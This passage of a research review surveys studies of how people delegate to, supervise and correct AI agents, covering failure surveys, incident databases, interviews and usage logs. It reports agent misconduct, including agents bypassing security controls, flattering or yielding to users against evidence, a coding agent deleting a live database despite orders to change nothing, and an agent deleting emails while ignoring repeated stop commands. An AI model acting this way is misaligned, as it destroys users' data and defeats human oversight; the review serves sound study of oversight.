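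| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | People who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Unwarranted certainty | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Reddit users reported the last two failures equally often, but far more survey respondents had experienced the flattery. Across all 23 categories, the rankings by Reddit reports and by survey experience were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). The survey figures count people who had ever noticed a failure, whether it happened once or every day, so they aren't rates either. Each figure also comes from a very small group.

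People's unprompted memories are no better a guide to agent failures than Reddit. Before seeing any scenarios, the 73 participants had to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific event that counted as a delegation failure. Their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories, and nobody mentioned flattery. When shown the scenarios, participants recognised failures from every category. An interview or survey that only asks what went wrong will therefore miss many failures, even if people answer honestly. But scenarios may also lead some people to claim experiences they only half remember, so the true extent of failures could lie between what people recall unprompted and what they recognise in scenarios.

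### Serious failures and how people respond

Participants tended to expect the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice. The correlation between the rankings by severity and by ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. For example, participants rated bypassing a security control as both severe and hard to notice. If these ratings are accurate, people are more likely to miss severe failures than minor ones.

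Part of this pattern may come from unfamiliarity. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did people who only thought it could happen. Familiar failures would therefore tend to be rated as milder and easier to notice than unfamiliar ones, even if both were equally easy to spot. People can also report only the failures they noticed, so the one person who had seen an agent expose information may not have been the only one it happened to.

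People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious. But the participants were keen users, and anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience was unlikely to be in the sample.

When participants described what they would do differently, they most often said they would change the agent's instructions (36% of responses). They tended to restrict what the agent could do after a failure involving authority, and more often planned to check the work themselves after a misleading report. Users of an agent can try to correct how it behaves from then on, whereas users of a predictive tool can usually only accept or reject its next output.

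Instructions may not be enough, though, since the most common mismatch in the coding sessions was agents breaking them. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company's live database although its founder had told the agent to change nothing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions. A technical restriction can prevent the action if the agent can't get around it.

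### When a correction comes too late

The Replit case is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues drew from two public databases of AI failures. They count chatbots and voice assistants as agents, so they separated the 453 incidents in which a person took part at each step from the 242 in which the system worked more independently.

In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved the more independent systems. One coding agent deleted a company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another 42 incidents, somebody tried to regain control and failed. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, more than 200 emails were gone. The logs of such a session would show several failed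 interruptions.

These counts are even weaker evidence of frequency than Reddit posts, because the databases rely largely on press reports, and journalists seldom write about minor errors such as a misnamed file. The search also missed some cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection. The incidents do provide examples of hard-to-reverse damage, which was extremely rare in the coding sessions.

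They also show that undoing an action is different from correcting an answer. When a chatbot makes a false claim about someone, its maker can at least try to remove the claim, though in one case it returned after three days. An action can destroy what is needed to reverse it, such as a backup, and can affect people who have no access to the agent. While testing what it could do with a booking system, one agent removed another customer from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, it said it could not restore the customer's place.

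## Small observed studies, interviews and surveys of agent users

To learn which tasks people want to hand over to an agent, researchers have to ask them or watch them decide, because records of failures show only what people object to after an agent has acted. Most of these studies are small, and the larger ones are surveys in which people rate tasks without using an agent.

### What people say they would hand over

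*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey described 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as booking travel, finding recipes and getting support in emotional distress. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings.

The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "none" in 16% of the ratings and "the entire amount" in 15%, so most answers fell in between. The table shows three areas, including those with the highest and lowest averages.

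| Area | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) | Wanted the AI to do none | Wanted the AI to do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% | 21% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 19% | 17% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 32% | 10% |

Personal finance is near the middle partly because people disagreed about it. Of the nine areas, it had the second-highest share of "none" answers and the third-highest share of "all" answers.

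On a scale from 1 to 5, people's trust averaged 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both. They trusted the team more than the AI alone, but hardly more than the human alone. The team may not deserve the highest rating, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, most of which tested advice, people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

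Within a team, people wanted the AI to take only a moderate lead (2.65 out of 5). With other factors held constant, how much collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much of the task they wanted the AI to do. Someone can want an agent to do nearly all the work and still want a say in it. For example, one person wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

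Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep oversight or final authority while an AI does much of the work, but the written answers support this only weakly. People wanted the AI to carry out the task itself in 48% of answers, help or support in 66%, and both in 26%. Only 8.8% explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overruling what the AI did. The share who want this is probably higher, because the question was how the AI should do the task, and people often leave out things they aren't asked about. For instance, the agent users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues recalled far fewer kinds of failure unprompted than they recognised from examples.

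People also want to keep some activities for their own sake. Those who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, but the relationship was weak. With other factors held constant, going from the lowest to the highest rating changed the amount of automation people wanted, on the scale from 0 to 4, by:

worry about fulfilment: 4 × (−0.077) ≈ −0.3

trust in the agent: 4 × 0.473 ≈ +1.9

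The analysis adjusts for differences between areas, so its estimate would miss the effect of enjoyment if people keep creative work to themselves because they enjoy nearly all of it. The area is also a poor guide to what people enjoy. Wheeler and colleagues say people may value handling communication themselves, but communication had the highest share of ratings for complete automation, at 25%.

The trust figure also needs caution. People rated their trust and their wish for automation in the same short questionnaire, so both answers may reflect how much they liked the idea. Most also viewed AI favorably, and nobody saw an agent make a mistake.

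*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford University survey of 1,500 workers, alongside 52 AI experts' assessments of what the technology could do. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of 844 tasks across 104 occupations, mainly because it would free time for more valuable work. Stanford (2025) summarises that workers want repetitive tasks automated while they keep agency and oversight.

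Wheeler and colleagues note that workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than the experts thought technically necessary. The workers weren't necessarily wrong, because a person may want to control a task even if it is easy to automate. The experts also made their judgements in 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since.

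### Stated wishes and actual use

People use agents less than their stated wishes might suggest. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using agents this often is probably lower across the profession, because the respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude. But the question left out people who use agents only through desktop apps.

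Use also varied more than general attitudes would explain. Among economists, 39% used coding agents weekly, compared with 4% of education researchers, and doctoral students and postdocs used them more than twice as often as tenured professors. Among those who used coding agents, 97% had AI write code, but only a third of all AI users had asked it to draft prose. Researchers may want to delegate technical work and do the writing themselves, but they may also find AI better at code or worry about what journals will accept.

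In everyday life, what people say they would delegate is closer to what they do delegate. People in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues seldom refused help with learning, and courses were among the most common uses of Perplexity's browser agent. But these were different samples, and nobody has asked a large group of people what they would delegate and then tracked what those people delegated.

### Delegation regret

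Pochampally and colleagues watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. The students all knew ChatGPT, but none had used a similar agent. Each student did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, then rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
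|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check it | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

High stakes alone did not make the students want more control. The assignment had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval, apparently because the agent only identified the right file, which the student could check before submitting. With the email, the agent itself sent the message to someone else.

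Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students become wary when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. They also classed the assignment task as irreversible and rated privacy as moderate for both tasks, so neither rating by itself can explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on whether the agent or the user takes the irreversible step. Privacy did bother some students in another task, where the agent read financial documents unrelated to the question.

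Visibility to others may not be enough to make people object to an agent's action. In Yan's laboratory study, people usually let an agent phone the airport but seldom let it post publicly about the trip, although both actions reach other people and are hard to take back. Perhaps people keep control of actions that affect how others see them, such as emailing a professor, but neither study tested this.

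Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which a person feels when an agent does a job competently but takes a step the person would not have authorised. Most of the 20 students thought the email was adequate or good, but all of them objected that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a new file without telling them when it worked on the schedule.

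Some students regretted actions they had asked for. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, because they might have wanted to change the content. The agent had followed the instruction, but the student gave it before the email existed, so they had agreed to sending an email without approving what this one said.

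The study gives good reason to think such regret exists but doesn't show how common it is. The researchers inferred regret from comments rather than measuring it directly, and the question after each task asked for its most confusing or risky aspect, which invites complaints. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email task had the lowest success rating, so part of the fall in trust may be due to the agent's weaker work on that task. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without showing them to the user first, and an agent with a preview might have produced little regret. But the students knew that no professor would receive the email, and sending a real one might have bothered them more.

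Eighteen of the students thought the agent was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 thought it was more capable. No student ruled out using it.

### Barriers for new users

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports a study of 31 people who were new to agents and used two commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants thought aloud while they planned a holiday, made slides for a talk or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Each person did two tasks of about 20 minutes. The researchers had chosen simple tasks they knew the agents could do, and most people finished them reasonably well, but participants repeatedly ran into five kinds of difficulty.

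| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| People did not know what the agent could do or needed from them | Asked to take over and sign in to a website, one person thought they had to make the slides |
| The agent took trust for granted | One person did not want to give it a Google login |
| The agent did not adapt to different ways of working | Some wanted a hand in every slide, others just wanted the finished set |
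| Communication took too much effort | Important steps disappeared in long progress logs |
| The agent misjudged its own progress | It kept trying to use slide websites that it couldn't control |

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. When this happened, Operator usually froze without showing an error message. Some participants didn't realise anything had gone wrong, while others blamed the website, their security settings or themselves. Users who can't tell whether an agent is working, stuck or waiting have little basis for deciding when to step in.

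People were also unsure how to fix poor work. Some expected starting again to be quicker than asking for changes, and several wanted a button to pause or stop the agent. Many felt their first instruction had to be perfect, because the agent might do a lot of unwanted work before they could correct it. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling".

Participants still gave the agents high marks on a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100. Manus averaged 91 for slides and 78 for the holiday task, while Operator averaged 70 for slides and 89 for the holiday task. Each average comes from only 10 to 13 people, and participants sometimes praised an agent even when the task had failed, possibly because they were impressed by something new. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that people can supervise an agent well.

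The researchers did not compare the agents with a chatbot, so they can't say which difficulties are specific to agents. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent, and newer products may freeze less. Better models are less likely to remove the differences in what people want. Some participants wanted regular progress reports and others wanted only the final result, so no single display would have suited them all.

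### How developers oversee agents

Experienced developers have several ways to supervise an agent, while new users had trouble finding any. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used software agents several times a week. The paper describes four forms of oversight work, based on these interviews from July and August 2025.

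| Form of oversight | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior limits | Before the developer gives the agent a task | Listing files that the agent must never delete |
| Joint planning | Before the agent starts work | Agreeing on a design and splitting the job into small parts |
| Live monitoring | While the agent works | Looking through its log and stopping it if necessary |
| Later review | After the agent finishes | Reading the changed code and running tests |

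The interviews show that much oversight happens before an agent does anything. One developer kept a file of instructions for the agent and called it the "most important asset" to maintain, while others left the settings unchanged. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the division into these stages partly reflects their questions.

Developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers delegated small tasks that the agent finished quickly. One developer found that interrupting an agent with a new instruction seldom corrected it, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

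These accounts are some evidence against Anthropic's view that experienced users monitor agents actively. The published coding sessions also provide some, since developers usually objected after the agent had finished a turn rather than interrupting it. But seventeen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and developers who hand over longer jobs may have more reason to watch.

How carefully developers reviewed the finished work depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Developers also found agents' code harder to review than their own, and each correction could change other parts of the program, so they had to check it again. To save time, they used four shortcuts. Other studies suggest how each can fail:

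| Shortcut | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is too | In the experiment by He and colleagues, some top-rated plans still led to wrong results |
| If the code passes its tests, it is correct | Every silent defect in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the automatic checks |
| A quick look will reveal problems | In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable |
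| The agent can be trusted on unfamiliar subjects | In the study by Ma and colleagues, novices missed a basic flaw in their models |

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The other studies show that users miss errors when they take these shortcuts, but not that a full review would be worth the time it takes.

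Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers' employers were mostly well-funded technology firms, where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. Developers who have to pay for every attempt may plan more carefully or watch the agent more closely.

### Where scientists set limits

Scientists have to answer for their methods as well as their results, so they have further reasons to limit an agent. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by Ai2, an institute that builds AI models and research tools, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), all 17 worked in the US, and no single boundary that held for every task emerged from the interviews.

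Many of the scientists would gladly have an agent handle large datasets, code, records of procedures and administrative work, but they set conditions on validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. For example, several checked an AI system's claims against the original publications, and some worried that it would find only the studies that supported a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that even a correct result may be unusable if researchers can't inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent opened files it had no permission to use. As with delegation regret, an agent can produce a good output and still have behaved unacceptably.

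Some limits on using AI were unrelated to the quality of the agent's work. An early-career biologist deliberately used less AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Anthropic's trial with software engineers gives this choice some support, because engineers who had an AI assistant learned less about a new library.

Physical work limits the use of AI in another way. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories and in the field. For some of their procedures, such as surgery to implant sensors in the brains of rodents, the consequences of an AI error would be too serious to risk.

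Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up after about a third of their requests, for instance to ask ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise an answer. They did so more often when a request needed greater expertise. This fits the selective checking that Ai2's interviewees described, but the logs don't show checks made outside the chat, such as looking up the original paper. The study also covers ChatGPT use in general, not agents specifically.

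### Findings that recur and findings from one sample

The best-supported finding is that people decide task by task how much to delegate. The US adults, students, developers and scientists all did this, in studies that used quite different methods. People also repeatedly wanted a say in important steps even when they thought the agent was competent. The engineering students in the study by Chiatti and colleagues kept some control in most cases where their trust was high.

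Users across these studies also objected to how agents behaved. The scientists cared about which files an agent opened, the students about actions it took without announcing them, and the developers in the published coding sessions about instructions it did not follow.

Other findings still depend on one small group, including the explanation that delegation regret comes from irreversible, visible actions, and the particular difficulties that new users had with Operator and Manus. The coding sessions support the finding that users rarely monitor agents live, but the reasons for this come only from the interviews.

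Even the findings that recur across these studies come from a narrow range of people, mostly computer science students, professional developers, researchers and frequent chatbot users. Agreement between the studies therefore can't show that people who seldom use AI would want the same things. Those people might want more control or have less idea of what to ask for.

### What people can report about their own oversight

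Asking people is the most direct way to learn why they delegate. Logs can show that a developer never opened an agent's reasoning, but not whether the developer thought it was unreliable, too long or unnecessary for a small task. They also can't show that a biologist avoided using an agent in order to learn a skill.

The reasons people give may still be incomplete. The analysts in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, for instance, seldom mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, cautions that participants may not have remembered or reported their experiences accurately, and that people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part.

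People's own accounts of how much control they keep are less reliable. In the study by Ma and colleagues, more than half of the novices kept less control than they had said they would.

Agent users can tell researchers least about whether their own oversight works, because they can't report errors they didn't notice. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had used an agent to build a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Someone who knows Go would have to check the code to find out whether that review caught the agent's mistakes.

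## Why data on how people work with agents remain scarce

Researchers who study how people supervise agents seldom have both records of real work and a reliable account of which parts of it were wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we know surprisingly little" about how people use agents in the real world. By the end of the year, researchers had learned a good deal more about how programmers use them, but not much more about how people in other occupations do.

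### How much evidence there is

Public records of coding agents have grown fastest. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) contains 635,886 runs of agents on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. A developer gives the agent a task, and the agent works on GitHub's computers and submits its changes for review. Anyone can see these runs if the project is public, so the researchers didn't have to recruit developers and could include failed runs.

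The table compares this collection with nine other bodies of evidence.

| Source | Design | Sample | Field of work | Period covered | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Laboratory experiment | 248 people | Everyday tasks | One session | The researchers |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Randomized trial | 50 analysts | Data analysis | About an hour each | Anthropic researchers |
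| Pochampally and colleagues | Observed tasks | 20 students | Student tasks | One session | The researchers |
| Anthropic | Company logs | Millions of interactions | Mostly coding | About five months | Anthropic |
| Johnston and colleagues | Company logs | Codex users | Coding and office work | About ten months | OpenAI |
| Yang and colleagues | Company logs | Hundreds of millions of interactions | Everyday and office tasks | Four months | Perplexity |
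| Baumann and colleagues | Sessions that developers chose to share | Almost 18,000 sessions | Coding | Eight months | Public |
| Tang and colleagues | Sessions that developers published | 20,574 sessions | Coding | 20 months | Public |
| Richards and colleagues | Public GitHub records | 635,886 runs | Coding | 17 months | Public |
| Mittal and colleagues | Reddit posts | 163,487 posts | Mixed, with much coding | 18 months | Public |

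Eight of the ten collections appeared in 2026, and some are still growing. SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, expanded from 205 projects in April to 707 in September.

All three public collections of sessions come from coding, and similar collections from other fields are hard to find. For *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study based on SWE-chat, the researchers considered two collections from outside coding to test whether their results held there. One listed only the type and screen position of each action, with none of the agent's words. They didn't process the other in time, so all their conclusions are about coding agents. Tang and colleagues also took part of their sample from SWE-chat, so there are fewer independent samples than papers.

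The long periods in the table show how long each collection ran, but a given developer may appear in it only once. The sizes are also hard to compare because Richards and colleagues count each run of the agent as a session, while Baumann and colleagues count a whole conversation as one. The 635,886 runs in the newer collection are best compared with the 229,000 user messages in SWE-chat. This makes the newer collection about three times as large, rather than the 35 times suggested by comparing session counts.

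None of the ten studies compares an agent with a predictive tool on the same task. The experiments were short and used invented tasks. The long-running records don't show which of the agent's actions were mistakes, and more logs of the same kind wouldn't either.

### Research built around advice

Data on agents are scarce partly because researchers have habitually studied simpler forms of collaboration with AI. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025) screened 3,412 papers and reviewed 105, dating from 2013 to June 2023, in which people made complete decisions with an AI system. Simple forms of collaboration dominated, with little support for real back-and-forth between the person and the system.

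To compare the studies, the reviewers broke each one into small actions, such as predicting an outcome, displaying evidence, changing an output or delegating a decision. Researchers had already studied delegation, but in these papers it meant passing a decision to the AI or to the person rather than handing over a job made up of many actions.

The review shows that the methods researchers already had when agents became available suit a person who judges one recommendation at a time. It can't show that researchers were ignoring agents, because it only looked for decision tasks and its search ended before most current agents existed. It also left out games on the grounds that they are more complex and less constrained, which is equally true of much of the work people give to agents.

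Newer research has some of the same limits. Samu and colleagues reviewed it and concluded that little is known about how trust, reliance and expertise change over time. The long-term field evidence they describe comes from interviews with logistics planners. A single session may be enough to measure how people respond to a forecast, but it can't show whether someone stops reading an agent's plans after a month. It also can't show whether delegation regret fades as people get used to an agent, a question Pochampally and colleagues leave to longer studies.

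Experiments that let people delegate can still be hard to connect with earlier work. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studied undergraduates who could either do a task themselves or ask an assistant to do it. It measured reliance by counting messages to the assistant, which doesn't separate careful from careless use. The researchers didn't ask about trust, so their results can't be compared with those of the many studies that measured it.

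### No agreed definition of an agent

Anthropic lists the lack of an agreed definition first among its reasons why agents are difficult to study, and researchers have to choose their own. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted a system as agentic if it was publicly available and interactive, worked in several steps, and used tools or took actions. They chose these criteria partly because nobody can properly analyse a system whose details are secret. An agent that a bank builds for its own staff would not count because it is not publicly available, even if it acted more freely than any of the 22 systems they examined.

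Companies usually distinguish agent use from other AI use by product. Johnston and colleagues treat Codex as an agent and ChatGPT as a conversational tool, but acknowledge that the two overlap. In one week in June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. Defining agent use as any use of a tool would have added more than a fifth of ChatGPT turns and excluded about 40% of Codex turns.

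Surveys are often even vaguer. Many don't separate the use of language models from the use of agents, as Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?*. Someone who reports using AI to plan a holiday may have asked for a list of museums or let an agent pay for the hotel. Incident data can also mix different kinds of system. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, for instance, include failures of chatbots and voice assistants. Pooling such studies without checking their definitions would mean averaging quite different kinds of behaviour.

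### Products that change during a study

Coding agents change so often that a study may describe a product that no longer exists. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) counted 1,911 versions in the release histories of five coding agents up to August 2026. Claude Code had 494 in about 18 months, or roughly 27 a month.

The researchers ran each version of each agent with the same short prompt and captured the first request it sent to its main model. An agent adds text to what the user types, including instructions on how to behave and descriptions of the tools it can use. In the latest version of each agent, the test prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. Some of the added text covers permissions and actions that are hard to reverse, so it can affect how much supervision the agent invites.

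Of the 1,867 measurable updates, 29% changed the instructions or the tools. Most of these changes were small, typically 2% of the request or less, so counting versions overstates how much the agents changed. But a few were large: one Claude Code update replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool for finding other tools, and an update the next day restored them. Two people taking part in the same experiment on consecutive days could have used noticeably different agents.

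Laboratory researchers can avoid this by keeping one version throughout. A field study can't easily do so. If Claude Code's updates changed the added text at the average rate for the five agents, a four-month study would include about 30 such changes:

27 × 4 × 0.29 ≈ 31

Changes in a product are also easy to confuse with changes in who uses it. The share of agent-written lines that ended up in the saved projects rose from 44.3% in the April release of SWE-chat to 59.4% in the September release. Between the two releases, the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the figures describe different groups of people using a different mix of agents. Agents may also have improved, or developers may have become less strict.

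### Records split between companies

Most detailed records of agent use belong to the companies that run the agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide how much access outsiders get to the most advanced AI systems, and that outsiders can often only send requests to the model. Researchers with only this access can test how a model behaves, but they can't see how customers supervise it.

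Even the company that makes the model may see only parts of an agent's work. When another business builds an agent on Claude, the agent sends Anthropic separate requests as it works, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of them belong to the same job. If the traveller's rebooking agent were built like this, its 50 steps could reach Anthropic as dozens of requests mixed in with those from thousands of other customers. Anthropic could judge whether a single step looked risky, but it couldn't reconstruct the whole job to measure how often people like her stop the agent halfway. Its figures on interruptions therefore come only from its own product, Claude Code.

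The missing information is often held by the organisations that deploy agents and the people who use them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists logs, complaints and records of human oversight among the evidence that outside inspectors would need from where AI is deployed and used. In the traveller's case, the travel company might know which payments she approved, but only she would know whether she got to her meeting on time. A researcher would need the cooperation of all three parties to follow one booking from request to result.

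Researchers can also misread a complete log, because software writes some of the messages labelled as the user's. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that these include automatic reminders and scheduled prompts. People wrote 74.8% of the "user" messages in a set of Claude Code sessions, but only 30.8% in sessions with OpenClaw, the agent that students used in the study by Pochampally and colleagues. Counting every "user" message in the OpenClaw sessions as human would overstate human involvement more than threefold.

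### Long tasks and late results

Experiments with agents produce far less data for the same effort than experiments with predictive tools. In the first image-labelling experiment by Fügener and colleagues, 449 people labelled 100 photographs each, which gave almost 45,000 answers that could be marked right or wrong. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, 50 analysts made 200 technical decisions, none of which had a single correct answer. At the median time of 65 minutes per analyst, this took about 54 hours of skilled work.

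Real sessions are also hard to grade. *RealClawBench* (2026) turns logs of people using OpenClaw into tests for AI models. The researchers couldn't use the logs directly, because a session might contain private information, depend on files on the user's computer, leave the user's aim unstated or have no fixed standard of success. They kept only sessions whose aim they could work out and whose result a program could check. This selection is sensible for testing models, but in a study of supervision it would remove many of the unclear jobs that people probably find hardest to oversee.

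Results can also arrive long after an agent's work is done. When a program fails months after an agent worked on it, somebody has to trace the fault back through the agent's actions and everything people have changed since. Predictive tools can involve long delays too, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. But the lender can store each prediction and compare it with the repayment record.

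The GitHub collection partly solves this because Richards and colleagues linked runs to the proposed changes and their outcomes. Researchers can therefore see whether a project accepted an agent's work, but they can't tell whether the work was correct, since developers may accept code with silent defects.

Anthropic notes that people can run code to see if it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Evidence about how people supervise agents will therefore be harder to collect in those fields than in software, even if companies share their logs.

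### Studying agents through their tools

Researchers can learn something about agents without access to anyone's conversations. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools come in packages, and each package usually connects an agent to one service or environment, such as a calendar or a web browser. A language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or change something.

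Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. Packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Tool data can also help predict what agents will soon do. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions.

The data don't measure how often agents use these tools. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and a download doesn't prove that an agent called the tool. The analysis also counts each installation as one use of every tool in the package. For example, if a package has one tool for reading a calendar and four for changing it, a person who installs it only to read the calendar adds one use to the "read" category and four to "change". The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore better evidence of what agents can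 do than of what people have them do.

Downloads also over-represent developers. Software and other IT tools accounted for about 90% of downloads, compared with 80% of recorded uses on a separate platform. Stein acknowledges that the method becomes less informative as general tools grow more popular, because a tool that controls a web browser could be used to compare prices or to transfer money.

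The main limit of the data for studying trust and correction is that they don't record how people use the tools. They show that a payment tool exists and is popular, but not whether users approve each payment, set a limit or read the receipt.

### Consumer agents

Outside coding, agents have spread much faster than research on the people who use them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, its personal agent, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

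None of the evidence in the table covers either product. It is unclear whether any independent study of their users exists, but such a study could have followed people for only about three months so far. The number of people who supervise these agents is also uncertain, because people with accounts may not use them regularly.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* places Perplexity's Comet, an older consumer agent, at the highest level of autonomy among the agents it covers and reports no documented third-party testing. That information describes the product, but the large studies of what people do with Comet come from Perplexity. Independent researchers have mostly watched small groups, such as the 31 newcomers in the study by Shome and colleagues, try consumer agents on set tasks.

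Privacy probably makes data on personal agents harder to collect than data on coding agents. Many programmers already work in public, and publishing a session with a coding agent reveals little more than the code does. A personal agent's log may contain the user's emails, purchases and medical appointments, as well as messages from people who never agreed to take part in research.

### Ways of sharing data

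Asking users to share their sessions has produced some of the best public evidence. SWE-chat works this way, and *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses only sessions that developers and researchers had released. Developers have a reason to record their sessions because the records help them track how their code came about, a reason that people who use an agent to book holidays don't have.

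Opt-in collections can also lose the failures, as SWE-chat does when developers abandon the work. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. The sessions they have score 73.2 out of 100 for success on average. If a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be:

0.8 × 73.2 ≈ 58.6

Nobody knows the real share of abandoned sessions, so the size of the error is unknown too.

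Richards and colleagues collected public records without asking, so their data include failed runs but have other gaps. GitHub's Copilot agent carried out nearly all the runs, and only about 2% of the popular projects they checked had used the platform's agents. The data also leave out private projects and agents that run on a developer's own computer, where a person can most easily watch and interrupt them.

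Researchers can remove sensitive material before they publish. Richards and colleagues describe TraceLab, a collection of 4,265 conversations from 43 developers that leaves out what the developers and the agents wrote. Microsoft researchers went further and published only summary figures from 13.5 million conversations. Both approaches protect users, but without the text, outsiders can't tell a correction from a new request.

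Anthropic and OpenAI have a model read the conversations and give researchers only the totals, which lets them study far more people than would volunteer their sessions. However, Anthropic says privacy rules prevent its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they can check the model's labels only indirectly, for example against the company's internal data. Anthropic's system also drops any category with too few customers or actions. This protects people whose unusual use could identify them, but it could also hide a rare and serious failure.

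Signed consent can give researchers access to users' sessions. *Trace2Eval* (2026) studied sessions from users of a coding service who agreed to the research on the condition that sensitive details were removed first. The researchers haven't released the full collection, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis or use the same data to study new questions.

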